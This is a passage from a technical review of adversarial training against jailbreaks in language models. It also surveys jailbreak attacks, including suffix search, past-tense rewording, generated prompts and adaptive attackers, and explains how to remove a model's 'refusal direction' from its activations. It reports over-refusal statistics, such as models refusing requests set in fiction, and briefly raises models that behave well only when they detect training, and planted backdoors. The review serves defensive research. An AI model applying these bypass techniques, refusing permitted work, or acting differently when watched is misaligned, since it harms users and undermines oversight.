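CAT changes only what enters the network. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the disturbance goes into the activations of a later layer. Researchers had used the technique on image models since at least 2018. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied it to language models of up to 7 billion weights. They treat a network as two parts, early layers $f$ and later layers $g$:

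1. Run the early layers on an input $x_i$ to get its activations $f(x_i)$.
2. Find the disturbance $\delta_i$, of size at most $\epsilon$, that does most to raise the loss on the desired answer $y_i$.
3. Run the later layers on the disturbed activations and adjust the weights to lower that loss.

As a formula, this is

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

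The untargeted form of LAT needs no example of a harmful answer. The disturbance only has to push the model away from the desired answer, and the model is trained to produce that answer anyway.

Casper and colleagues hoped that this would reach failures nobody had thought of. They reasoned that there are far too many possible prompts to search, but that as a network processes a prompt, it gradually replaces the exact wording with more abstract features. Many ways of asking how to open the Corvane safe, including ones no tester has written, may produce similar activations after a few layers. One disturbance at that layer can then stand in for all of them. A search over disturbances can also reach activations that no real prompt produces, so in principle it covers more than a search over prompts.

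*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) gives an early version of this idea. It considers models that behave well during training because they detect that they are being trained. To see how such a model would behave in real use, developers could try to write an input that it would mistake for real use, but this could be very hard. If the network represents "this is training" somewhere in its activations, changing that representation directly may be easier.

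The argument holds only if the disturbance is in the right layer and large enough. Training can still miss a failure whose activations lie further than $\epsilon$ from those of every training prompt, just as a search around present-tense prompts can miss a past-tense request. Casper and colleagues found the results sensitive to the choice of layer. In one setting, they disturbed layer 4 of the 32 in a Llama 2 model. They had no principled way to set $\epsilon$, because a distance between activations has no obvious meaning. They did not test their models on jailbreaks. Some poorly configured runs strengthened planted backdoors (behaviours trained to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger).

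Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a network's internal activations, but the loss still depends only on the network's output. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning supervises a model's behaviour and does not directly shape its internal knowledge.

### Aiming the disturbance at a harmful answer

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the disturbance a specific goal. Their targeted LAT works as follows:

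1. Take a harmful request $x$ with two answers, a refusal $\bar{y}$ and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$. They had one model write the refusals and another, more compliant model write the harmful answers.
2. Add a separate disturbance at each of several layers (8, 16, 24 and 30 in a 32-layer model), only at the positions of the request's tokens. Use gradients to lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$.
3. With the disturbances still in place, adjust the weights to lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}}$.
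4. In the same update, lower a loss on harmless prompts, with no disturbance.

If $\delta$ stands for all the disturbances together, the two opposing losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-\log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P_\theta(\bar{y}\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}}=-\log P_\theta(\bar{y}\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

The defence loss is the sum of R2D2's toward and away losses, so it also rewards refusal. For the harmless prompts, Sheshadri and colleagues either trained the model on good answers from a dataset or penalised its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, a measure of how far its next-token probabilities have moved. They found that the KL penalty better preserved the skills of more capable models.

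Sheshadri and colleagues thought that fine-tuning, including adversarial fine-tuning, mostly suppresses harmful capabilities without removing them. They hoped that LAT would help to remove the parts of the network responsible for unwanted behaviour. This is plausible because a disturbance that pushes the activations directly towards compliance makes recognising suspicious wording less useful, so training has to change the later computation that leads to a harmful answer. But training could either weaken that computation or build a stronger refusal that overrides it, and the loss is the same either way. They concluded that their results supported the hypothesis but did not confirm it, and they left the study of mechanisms to later work.

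When they wanted a model to lose knowledge, they changed the loss. For each text in a collection to be forgotten, with tokens $t_1, t_2, \ldots$, they kept the disturbance and minimised

$$-\sum_j \log\big(1-P_\theta(t_j\mid t_{<j},\delta)\big)$$

This makes every token of the text less likely, even when the model is given all the earlier tokens, and does not reward the model for refusing.

Later work has reduced the computation needed for latent training or changed the training data. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a method that trains a small set of changes to the activations instead of all the weights, and finds its attacks on a smaller copy of the network that keeps only the most important neurons. Its experiments covered classifiers built from language models, not models that write answers. *Latent Personality Alignment*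 (2026) describes training on data about personality traits, with no specific harmful behaviours, so that the model's good character might carry over to requests it has never seen. Because the training never mentions harmful knowledge, its objective does not specifically target that knowledge for removal.

### Combining words and vectors

A thoroughly rewritten request can lie outside the small neighbourhood that CAT searches, and looking for rewritten requests throughout training is slow. The method in *MixAT* (2025) starts from a rewritten request and then disturbs its vectors:

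1. Generate paraphrases of each harmful request with an attack called PAP, which rewrites requests in natural language using a set of fixed strategies.
2. For each batch of training examples, use the paraphrases with probability $\alpha$ and the plain requests otherwise.
3. Search for the worst disturbance of the embeddings around whichever version was chosen.
4. Adjust the weights using the same three kinds of loss as CAT: away, toward and ordinary skill.

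If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of $x$, the attacks that MixAT can use are

$$\{\,E(x')+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon\,\}$$

If we picture each request as a point, CAT covers a small ball around it. MixAT also covers balls around paraphrases of the request, some of them far away. A variant called DualAT covers the ball around the original request but treats each paraphrase as a single point, because it doesn't perturb the paraphrases. The PAP paraphrases take little compute to produce, but adding suffixes found by GCG multiplied the compute needed for training by eight.

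MixAT's objective rewards refusal over a larger region than CAT's does. Inside that region the two reward the same behaviour.

### Covering more natural prompts

Paraphrases made with a fixed set of strategies still cover only part of what people might write. The second model that Hu and colleagues use to work backwards from harmful replies to prompts is a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, whereas a diffusion model learns to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, including at the beginning. Their method, distributional adversarial training, uses it like this:

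1. Fix a harmful target $\hat{y}$ and have the diffusion model fill in 1,000 different prompts that could have led to it.
2. Try each prompt on the model under training, have a judge model score the replies, and keep the 16 most effective prompts.
3. Disturb the embeddings of these prompts as in CAT.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the away and toward losses, plus a KL penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless prompts.

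The full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid\hat{y})}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;\log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid E(x)+\delta)-\log P_\theta(\bar{y}\mid E(x)+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

where $p(x\mid\hat{y})$ is the diffusion model's distribution over prompts for that target and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. In the main experiments this gave 1,600 prompts. Hu and colleagues set no limit on the size of $\delta$, only on the number of search steps, which left them one setting fewer to tune.

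Hu and colleagues distinguish prompts that exploit a quirk of one network from prompts that would naturally come before a harmful answer in ordinary text. Natural prompts tend to work on many models because the models were trained on much the same text. GCG suffixes mostly exploit quirks, while the diffusion model supplies natural prompts. Hu and colleagues define the aim of adversarial training as output safety, which means that the model should not produce harmful content whatever the prompt. A model can fully meet this aim and still retain harmful knowledge, provided it never outputs it.

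### Weighting the hardest examples and regularising the embeddings

All of these methods average the loss over their training examples. If a model refuses 99 attacks firmly and gives in to one, the average can look good. WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leaves the attacks as they are and changes how their losses add up:

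1. Run an existing method, such as CAT, CAPO or MixAT, to get an adversarial loss $\ell_i$ for each of $n$ examples.
2. Set a number $\lambda$, either by learning it along with the weights or by solving for its best value at each update.
3. Adjust the weights to lower

$$\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\ell_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)$$

The constant $r$ limits how far the weighting can move from equal shares, and $\kappa$ keeps the calculation stable. Suppose three examples have a loss of 0 and a fourth has a loss of 4. The fourth has 25% of the influence on the next update in a plain average, 95% if $\lambda+\kappa$ is 1, and 33% if $\lambda+\kappa$ is 10. WARDEN therefore gives more weight to refusals where the model currently refuses least reliably.

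Fu and Wang changed CAT in another way, based on their theory of why it works. The embedding matrix, which holds the vectors for all tokens, stretches some directions of space more than others, and its singular values $\sigma_1,\ldots,\sigma_d$ measure by how much. Leaving out factors that do not depend on the matrix, the main term of their bound on the error under attack is

$$\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}$$

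where $\epsilon$ is the size of the disturbance in training. Uneven singular values make this fraction larger. With $\epsilon=0.5$, it is 2.8 for singular values of 1, 1 and 1, but 224 for 0.1, 1 and 1.9, although both sets have the same average. Their method, ER-CAT, therefore adds a penalty for unevenness to CAT's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER-CAT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar{\sigma})^2$$

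Here $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average singular value and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The new term rewards evenly spread embeddings and does not depend on any particular harmful content. Fu and Wang were surprised that changing $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1 made little difference, which they attribute to how their optimiser rescales gradients. This leaves some doubt about whether the penalty helps for the reason the theory gives.

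### Redirecting harmful states with circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are often compared with adversarial training but work on a different principle. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that adversarial training supervises outputs, so the internal states that produce harmful text stay accessible once an attacker gets past the refusal. Their method trains on those states directly and searches for no attacks:

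1. Collect harmful texts, and a second set of texts, including ordinary conversations, on which the model should not change. If the model already refuses well, remove the requests from the harmful set and keep only the answers, since a request might set off a refusal.
2. Run the original model and the copy under training on the same text, and record their activations, $r$ and $r'$.
3. On harmful texts, lower the rerouting loss. On the other texts, lower the retain loss:

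$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}}=\max\big(0,\cos(r,r')\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\lVert r-r'\rVert$$

4. Shift the balance as training proceeds. The rerouting loss has all the weight at the start, and the two have equal weights at the end.

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The objective therefore rewards the model for having a different internal state when it processes harmful text, until the angle reaches 90 degrees. The later layers cannot use these activations normally, so the model breaks off or produces nonsense. The loss applies to the internal state that produces the harmful answer, whichever prompt led to it, so the defence does not depend on detecting the attack.

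Zou and colleagues describe this as removing the model's ability to produce harmful outputs, but the loss does not guarantee that the underlying information is gone. Suppose the new network took the original activations in pairs and turned every pair $(a,b)$ into $(-b,a)$. The result is always at right angles to the original, so the rerouting loss is zero, yet anyone who reversed the rotation would recover every number. Real training may not produce anything this simple, but the example shows that the loss can be zero while all the information remains. Circuit-breaker training rewards redirecting the activations, and other tests are needed to measure how hard that redirection is to undo.

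### Why refusing satisfies the loss

The objectives of R2D2, CAT and targeted LAT each reward a refusal and penalise a harmful text. The table compares four versions of a model that receives an attack asking for the Corvane method. The target text $\hat{y}$ is a compliant opening followed by a correct first step, so its probability is the probability of the opening multiplied by the probability of the step given the opening. The last column gives the sum of R2D2's toward and away losses, calculated from invented probabilities.

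| Version of the model | Chance of refusal | Chance of compliant opening | Chance of correct step after that opening | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.56 |
| Refuses but still knows | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Has forgotten but does not refuse | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1.20 |
| Has forgotten and refuses | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

A model that refuses to give a harmful method does as well whether or not it retains knowledge of that method. A model that has lost the knowledge but does not refuse does much worse, because it attempts an answer and gets a step wrong.

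CAT's away loss offers some extra reward for forgetting, because it keeps falling as the target becomes less likely. But the log probability of the target is a sum over its tokens, so making the opening a thousand times less likely lowers that sum exactly as much as making the correct step a thousand times less likely. If the target is only a compliant opening, it contains no dangerous information, and the away loss only discourages the model from starting to comply.

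The loss term for ordinary skill also pushes training towards refusal rather than erasure. A model's knowledge of the Corvane safe overlaps with its knowledge of locks, metalwork and repair manuals, which it may need to answer harmless questions well. Erasing the method could therefore raise the loss on ordinary prompts, while refusing only harmful requests leaves that loss unchanged.

None of this proves that trained models keep their knowledge. If the target is a full harmful answer, gradient descent lowers the probability of every token in it, including the instructions themselves and not just the first few tokens. Training might damage the knowledge as a side effect, or it might teach the model to break off partway through an answer. The loss would be low either way, so nobody can tell from it which happened.

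Researchers who want a model both to forget an answer and to refuse to give it have had to train for each separately. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, points out that a model may stop giving the original answer but make up another. It therefore uses one loss to suppress the answer and another to teach the model to decline. The refusals come from a frozen teacher model prompted to treat the answer as unknown. The teacher still tends to complete the answer if the text so far contains part of it, so the method has to set the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero before the student model learns from the teacher, to avoid teaching the student the answer again.

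## Tests with jailbreaks not used in training

Testing a model on jailbreaks not used in training shows whether the refusals it learned from one set of attacks extend to others. In the comparison below, the same trained model complied with 4% of harmful requests under one attack and 88% under another.

### Five attacks on the same requests

Hu and colleagues compared their distributional adversarial training with earlier defences on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They took the harmful requests for training from HarmBench and tested on 100 from another collection, JailbreakBench. To make the results easier to reproduce, they ran the attacks with a public toolbox, *AdversariaLLM* (2025). There were five attacks:

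- GCG, the search for suffixes
- PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, here for 20 rounds
- Best-of-N, which sends 1,000 randomly garbled copies of the request, with scrambled words and odd capitals
- the plain request, sent 1,000 times in the hope of one unlucky reply
- generated prompts, which a diffusion model writes to fit a harmful reply

A judge model scored each reply for harmfulness from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful on a request if any reply scored above 0.5. The table gives success rates on Llama in per cent.

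| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Generated prompts | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original safety training | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| Continuous adversarial training (CAT) | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT, with GCG suffixes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
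| Distributional adversarial training | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

CAT perturbs only the vectors of its training requests, so the model had not been trained against suffixes, rewritten requests or garbled spelling, but it still resisted most of them. Best-of-N's success rate fell from 99% to zero. Adversarial training therefore generalises beyond the attacks it uses, in this case far beyond them.

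The generated prompts still worked on 88% of requests. For CAT, LAT and MixAT, the last two columns are equal because the other four attacks never succeeded on a request where the generated prompts had failed.

The new method does much better than the others, at 36%, but the comparison favours it. It trains on prompts from the same kind of generator, so for this defence alone, the generated prompts were not really a held-out attack. If they are excluded, its lead on Llama disappears. The other four attacks together must have succeeded on between 8% and 18% of requests for the new method, 13% to 17% for CAT and 4% to 10% for MixAT. The lower figure is the success rate of the most successful single attack, and the higher one assumes that no two attacks succeeded on the same request. MixAT also had an advantage in this comparison, since it had trained on GCG suffixes.

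The new method did better on Qwen, where at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests, compared with 93% for CAT and 75% for MixAT. Without the generated prompts, the rate was at most 8% for the new method and at least 14% for CAT.

### Prompts that exploit one model and prompts that work on many

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by the difference between model-specific and natural prompts, which they call data-specific. Let $\tilde q(x)$ be the probability of a prompt $x$ among all the prompts that lead to harmful replies in ordinary text, and let $\tilde p_\theta(x)$ be the same probability according to a model with weights $\theta$. For a natural prompt, $\tilde q(x)$ is high and different models roughly agree on it:

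$$\tilde q(x)\approx\tilde p_{\theta_1}(x)\approx\tilde p_{\theta_2}(x)$$

For a model-specific prompt,

$$\tilde q(x)<\tilde p_{\theta_1}(x),\qquad \tilde p_{\theta_1}(x)\gg\tilde p_{\theta_2}(x)$$

Here, unlike the second model, the first treats the prompt as likely to lead to harm, although there is little basis for this in ordinary text.

Natural prompts should therefore transfer between models. In the jailbreak survey *SoK*, Xu and colleagues define an attack's transfer ratio as its success rate on a new model divided by its rate on the model it was made for. Hu and colleagues made attacks against Llama-3-8B and tried them on five other models, two of which were versions of Llama defended with LAT and circuit breakers. The generated prompts transferred much more often than GCG suffixes or garbled requests.

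Training on model-specific attacks does not cover natural prompts. A suffix attack adds noise to the Corvane request but leaves the request itself intact, so the model can learn to recognise it despite the noise. A natural prompt may elicit the same information with an ordinary sentence that resembles none of the training requests.

Hu and colleagues also trained a Llama model on the generated prompts alone, without disturbing their vectors. Generated prompts then succeeded on 23% of requests, GCG on 20% and Best-of-N on 88%. The model's overall rate was 88%, the same as CAT's, although CAT was weak against generated prompts rather than Best-of-N.

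The effectiveness of the training prompts mattered as well as their number. For each harmful behaviour, Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective of 1,000 generated prompts and another on the 16 least effective, then adjusted for differences in how readily the models answered harmless requests. The first model resisted generated prompts on 78% of requests and the second on 39%. A model trained on a single effective prompt per behaviour resisted on 46%. Prompts that fail against an undefended model add little, which is some evidence that the benefit comes from covering real weak points rather than from having more data.

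### Requests in the past tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested a simple variation, rewording harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded 100 requests, with up to 20 versions of each. One target was R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained against GCG. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate on R2D2 rose from 23% for direct requests to 98% for past-tense ones. The rises were smaller with two other judges, from 21% to 56% and from 34% to 79%.

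R2D2 had the highest rate of the eight models in the main test, but this does not show that adversarial training made it worse, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test Zephyr, the model it started from. Zephyr already had weak refusals. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, which used a different set of requests, it complied with 82.5% of those asked directly. The result does show that after training against thousands of optimised suffixes, R2D2 could still be jailbroken by anyone who reworded a question.

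The same study compared past-tense questions, written in natural language, with known GCG suffixes made for another model, Vicuna. The suffixes succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. The past-tense questions, scored by the same judge, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

Developers who know about the past-tense jailbreak can easily train a model to resist it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on another 50. The jailbreak's success rate fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the training data, and to zero when they made up 5%. The model also refused more harmless requests on similar topics. Its refusal rate on these rose from 3% before fine-tuning to 6% with 2%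 refusals in the data, 22% with 5%, and 61% with 30%.

Developers cannot list every such variation by hand, so some use a second model to search for them. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model that had never seen a jailbreak template. It earned a reward only if its rewritten request got past the refusal and kept the original intent. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse the requests the attacker had found, and tested it with PAIR, three other rewriting attacks and translation into less common languages. Average harm scores fell by 43%, but by only 29% when they trained on prompts from PAIR instead, even though PAIR was one of the tests.

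Training on varied attacks therefore generalises better than training on one kind, but the first round still left more than half of the original harm score. Two further rounds of attack and training brought the total reduction to 76%. After the first round, the model refused 77% of translated JailbreakBench requests, down from 92% before training. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this drop to a slight weakening of the model's safety training in other languages.

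### What a successful attack proves

The CAT model is mostly a case of hiding, in the sense used earlier. It refuses most of the requests under four attacks but answers most of them under a fifth, so the training did not remove its willingness to comply. Because of how the judges work, these results don't show whether it still has accurate harmful knowledge.

Hu and colleagues used a scoring system called StrongREJECT, and Markasserithodi and colleagues used it too. The latter give its formula as

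$$\text{harm score}=(1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ and $s$ rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the answer is. Nothing in the formula measures whether the answer is correct. A model that had completely forgotten the Corvane method, but made up a fluent and detailed one, could score 1.

Many requests in these collections don't require special knowledge. JailbreakBench includes requests for harassment and disinformation, which any competent writer can produce. No training could remove the ability to write a false news story without damaging the ability to write a true one, so refusal is the only realistic aim for such requests.

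The numbers also depend on the judge. The same attack gave R2D2 a rate of 98% under one judge and 56% under another. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven open models and found that even their robustness ranking changed with the measure of success. Hu and colleagues used one judge with one threshold, so small differences between rows of their table may mean little, but the gap between 4% and 88% is too wide for that choice to explain.

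Failed attacks prove even less about capability. On 64 of the 100 requests, none of the five attacks worked on the Llama model with distributional training. These results show which inputs the training covers, but the capability could have been suppressed, hidden or removed. Hu and colleagues did not compare the model with one that had never learned the material.

### The cost in refusals and answer quality

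Researchers measure over-refusal with test sets such as XSTest, which is part of *AdversariaLLM* and has 250 hand-written harmless requests that look harmful. Before adversarial training, Hu and colleagues' Llama model answered 66.0% of these, or 165. Afterwards it answered 46.4% with CAT, 44.4% with LAT, 45.6% with MixAT and 46.4% with distributional training, which is about 50 fewer requests in each case. With circuit breakers it answered 67.2%, but that method had used XSTest in training, so the score is weak evidence of how the model treats other harmless requests.

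CAT and distributional training have the same XSTest score, but the overall attack success rate is 88% for CAT and 36% for distributional training. A general tendency to refuse can't account for that difference. On Qwen, this explanation is harder to rule out, because distributional training answered 46.4% of the harmless requests and CAT answered 54.4%.

Hu and colleagues also varied the strength of distributional training. When they tuned it so that Llama answered nearly as many harmless requests as before, Llama was about as robust to generated prompts as models trained with earlier adversarial methods. In the main comparison, those models had resisted the generated prompts on only 6% to 23% of requests, so most of the added protection depends on the model refusing more harmless requests.

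Markasserithodi and colleagues looked at which harmless requests their model refused. It answered 96% of questions about the privacy of public figures but only 16% of those about fictional characters, and 8% of requests set in games or stories. Harmful requests are often disguised as fiction, and the model seems to have learned to refuse requests because they involve fiction. They defend this as a reasonable trade-off because so many real jailbreaks use role play, though novelists might disagree. The same model refused none of 100 everyday requests, so a test made only of those would have missed the problem. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest's prompts are possibly becoming too easy for newer models, so XSTest may miss some of the problem too.

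The loss of general skill looks small on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Llama scored 63.8% before adversarial training and between 61.2% and 63.9% after it, depending on which of the four methods was used. But each MMLU answer is a single letter, so a model can keep its score while writing much worse.

Fu and Wang tested writing directly by having a judge model compare each model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, correcting for length. CAT cut Mistral-7B's win rate from 91% to 16% and Vicuna's from 77% to 37%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell only from 91% to 77%. Refusals and clumsy answers both lose these comparisons, so the win rate alone can't distinguish them. Either way, Mistral's drop is a large loss of usefulness, regardless of its exam results. *CHASE* also reports a drop, from 7.42 to 5.50 on a ten-point conversation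 test, mostly because of worse reasoning, while coding held up.

Two recent changes to CAT aim for a better balance between robustness and win rate, with mixed results. Fu and Wang's version, ER-CAT, raised Vicuna's win rate from 37% back to 65%, but doubled PAIR's success rate from 8% to 16%. On Llama 2, it cut PAIR's success rate from 13% to 5% with almost no change in the win rate. On a Llama 3 model, it lowered the win rate from 46% to 30% and added little robustness.

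Zhang and colleagues' WARDEN, which gives more weight to the hardest training examples, did best where attacks had succeeded most often against the original method, CAPO. On Mistral it lowered the average attack success rate from CAPO's 44% to 21%, and the model still answered 95% of a set of 40 simple harmless questions. On Zephyr the rate fell from 23% to 12%, but the share of harmless questions answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. One version for a Llama 3 model stopped every attack in the tests but answered only 65% of the harmless questions, down from 100%. The tests used 40 harmful requests and four well-known kinds of attack, and included nothing like Hu and colleagues' generated prompts. Zhang and colleagues say that giving hard examples more weight does not guarantee resistance to substantially different attacks.

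### Attackers who adapt

All of the attacks so far follow a fixed recipe. A determined person studies the defence, notices what it reacts to and changes approach.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early experiment with human attackers. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt, then paid contractors to write injuries it would miss. They retrained it on the contractors' successes, on automatic paraphrases of these, and on further examples the contractors found with a tool that suggested word changes. Contractors took 20 minutes on average to fool the first classifier and 44 to fool the last one. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes to 26. The injuries that still got through were milder and more often implied. Performance on ordinary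 stories did not get worse.

The project measured how much effort an attack takes, which a success rate does not measure. Its results are not evidence about latent capabilities, though, because each of the classifier's failures was a misclassification, as with image classifiers.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer defences, including special instructions, extra training and filters, with attacks fitted to each. Original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and 100% against circuit breakers. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, so lenient judges do not explain the result.

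None of the 12 was a chat model trained with CAT, LAT or R2D2, so the study does not show that those methods would be broken as easily. Nasr and colleagues argue from the history of image models that only training that searches for new attacks as it goes has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searches over. Hu and colleagues' generated prompts exposed that last limit.

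People also did better than an automated search in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one search, but a deployed model also faces hundreds of people.

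Automated attackers are also improving. In *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an attacking model keeps learning from the target's replies during the attack. With 120 attempts per request, its average success rate was 72.4%, compared with 55.9% for a method that only drew more samples. If adversarially trained models are similarly vulnerable to this kind of attack, tests with fixed attacks overstate their safety.

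### Whether a costlier attack is a gain

Defenders can reply that training is useful if it makes attacks slower or more expensive, even if it doesn't stop them all. The way researchers count successes can hide this benefit. Suppose training lowers the chance that one attempt works from 1 in 5 to 1 in 500, and that attempts are independent. Someone who types 20 attempts by hand would then succeed 4% of the time instead of 99%. A program that makes 1,000 attempts would still succeed 86% of the time, and researchers who use such a program and count one success as enough will report the 86%. Xu and colleagues recommend in *SoK* that researchers also record the tokens and time an attack uses, since an attack that needs too much of either may be impractical.

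Nasr and colleagues are not persuaded that a defence is secure just because breaking it takes a lot of computation. Cryptographers consider a system secure when breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform, and a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips does not meet that standard. Nasr and colleagues do accept that imperfect filters are useful against unskilled attackers, and the same argument should apply to imperfect refusals.

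Adversarial training has added the most effort to attacks that already required a lot of it. The added effort protects a model less when attackers can reuse a jailbreak that someone else found. A GCG suffix seldom works on another model, so an attacker with a new target usually has to search again. A natural prompt may be hard to find, but once it is published, anyone can use it, often on several models. The past-tense rewording needed no access to the weights and no technical skill, and it worked to some degree on every model that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried.

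## Studies of how refusal is represented inside the model

Jailbreak tests can reveal a harmful capability only if a prompt gets the model to answer. Someone with access to the weights can interfere with refusal directly by finding the internal activity associated with it, cancelling that activity, and reading the model's output.

### The refusal direction

As a network reads a request, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token, and every layer adds its output to that list. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these activations that separates the requests a chat model refuses from those it answers. Let $h(x)$ be the activations in a given layer at the last token of a request $x$, just before the reply begins. The refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

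$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}h(x)$$

Here $H$ is a set of harmful requests and $S$ a set of harmless ones. Averaging cancels most of what is particular to each request and leaves what the harmful ones have in common. To take the direction away, an attacker scales $r$ to length 1, which gives $\hat r$, and subtracts from every activation the part that lies along it:

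$$h'=h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

If activations had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 2) while harmless ones averaged (1, 2), the refusal direction would lie along the first number. Removing it would set that number to zero for every request and leave the second unchanged.

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They found that removing a single direction from a model's internal activations stopped it from refusing harmful requests, while adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones.

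Removing the refusal direction gives the model no harmful knowledge. The attacker computes the direction from requests without answers, and none of the requests has to mention the Corvane safe. If the model then gives the correct steps for opening one, they must already have been in its weights, whereas a retrained model may have learned them from its new training data.

This reasoning applies only to correct answers, and the studies below mostly count refusals or score how harmful a reply looks.

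### What jailbreaks change inside the model

Ordinary jailbreaks seem to work on the same refusal direction. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) collected successful jailbreaks from four kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and measured how each attack moved the activations compared with the plain request. On average the activations moved against the refusal direction, much more consistently than chance would explain. They then reran the jailbreaks while holding the activations along that direction at their usual level for plain harmful requests. This disabled nearly all of the attacks, so this movement was a cause of their success.

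In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found one set of features for harmful content and another for refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features, many of which people can interpret. When the researchers suppressed the harm features, the refusal features weakened too, and the probability that the reply would begin like a refusal fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Suppressing random features lowered it by 0.06 and 0.04. Jailbreaks suppressed the refusal features. In these models, recognising harm triggers refusal, and a jailbreak can interrupt this process without changing the model's knowledge of the subject.

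### Removing the direction after adversarial training

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested whether adversarial training makes refusal harder to remove. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat:

- the released model, with ordinary safety training
- the same model after adversarial training on its input vectors
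- the same model after latent adversarial training (LAT), with the disturbance in layer 4

For each version, they computed a refusal direction in layer 14 from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then removed it at every layer and every token. They tested the models on 520 harmful requests, 420 from the public AdvBench collection and 100 written by GPT-4. They also tried directions from one version on the others. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model still refused, with 95% confidence intervals.

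| Model under attack | Its own direction removed | Released model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 20.4 (16.9–23.9) | 20.4 (16.9–23.9) | 10.8 (8.1–13.4) |
| Trained on input vectors | 38.1 (33.9–42.3) | 24.0 (20.4–27.7) | 13.7 (10.7–16.6) |
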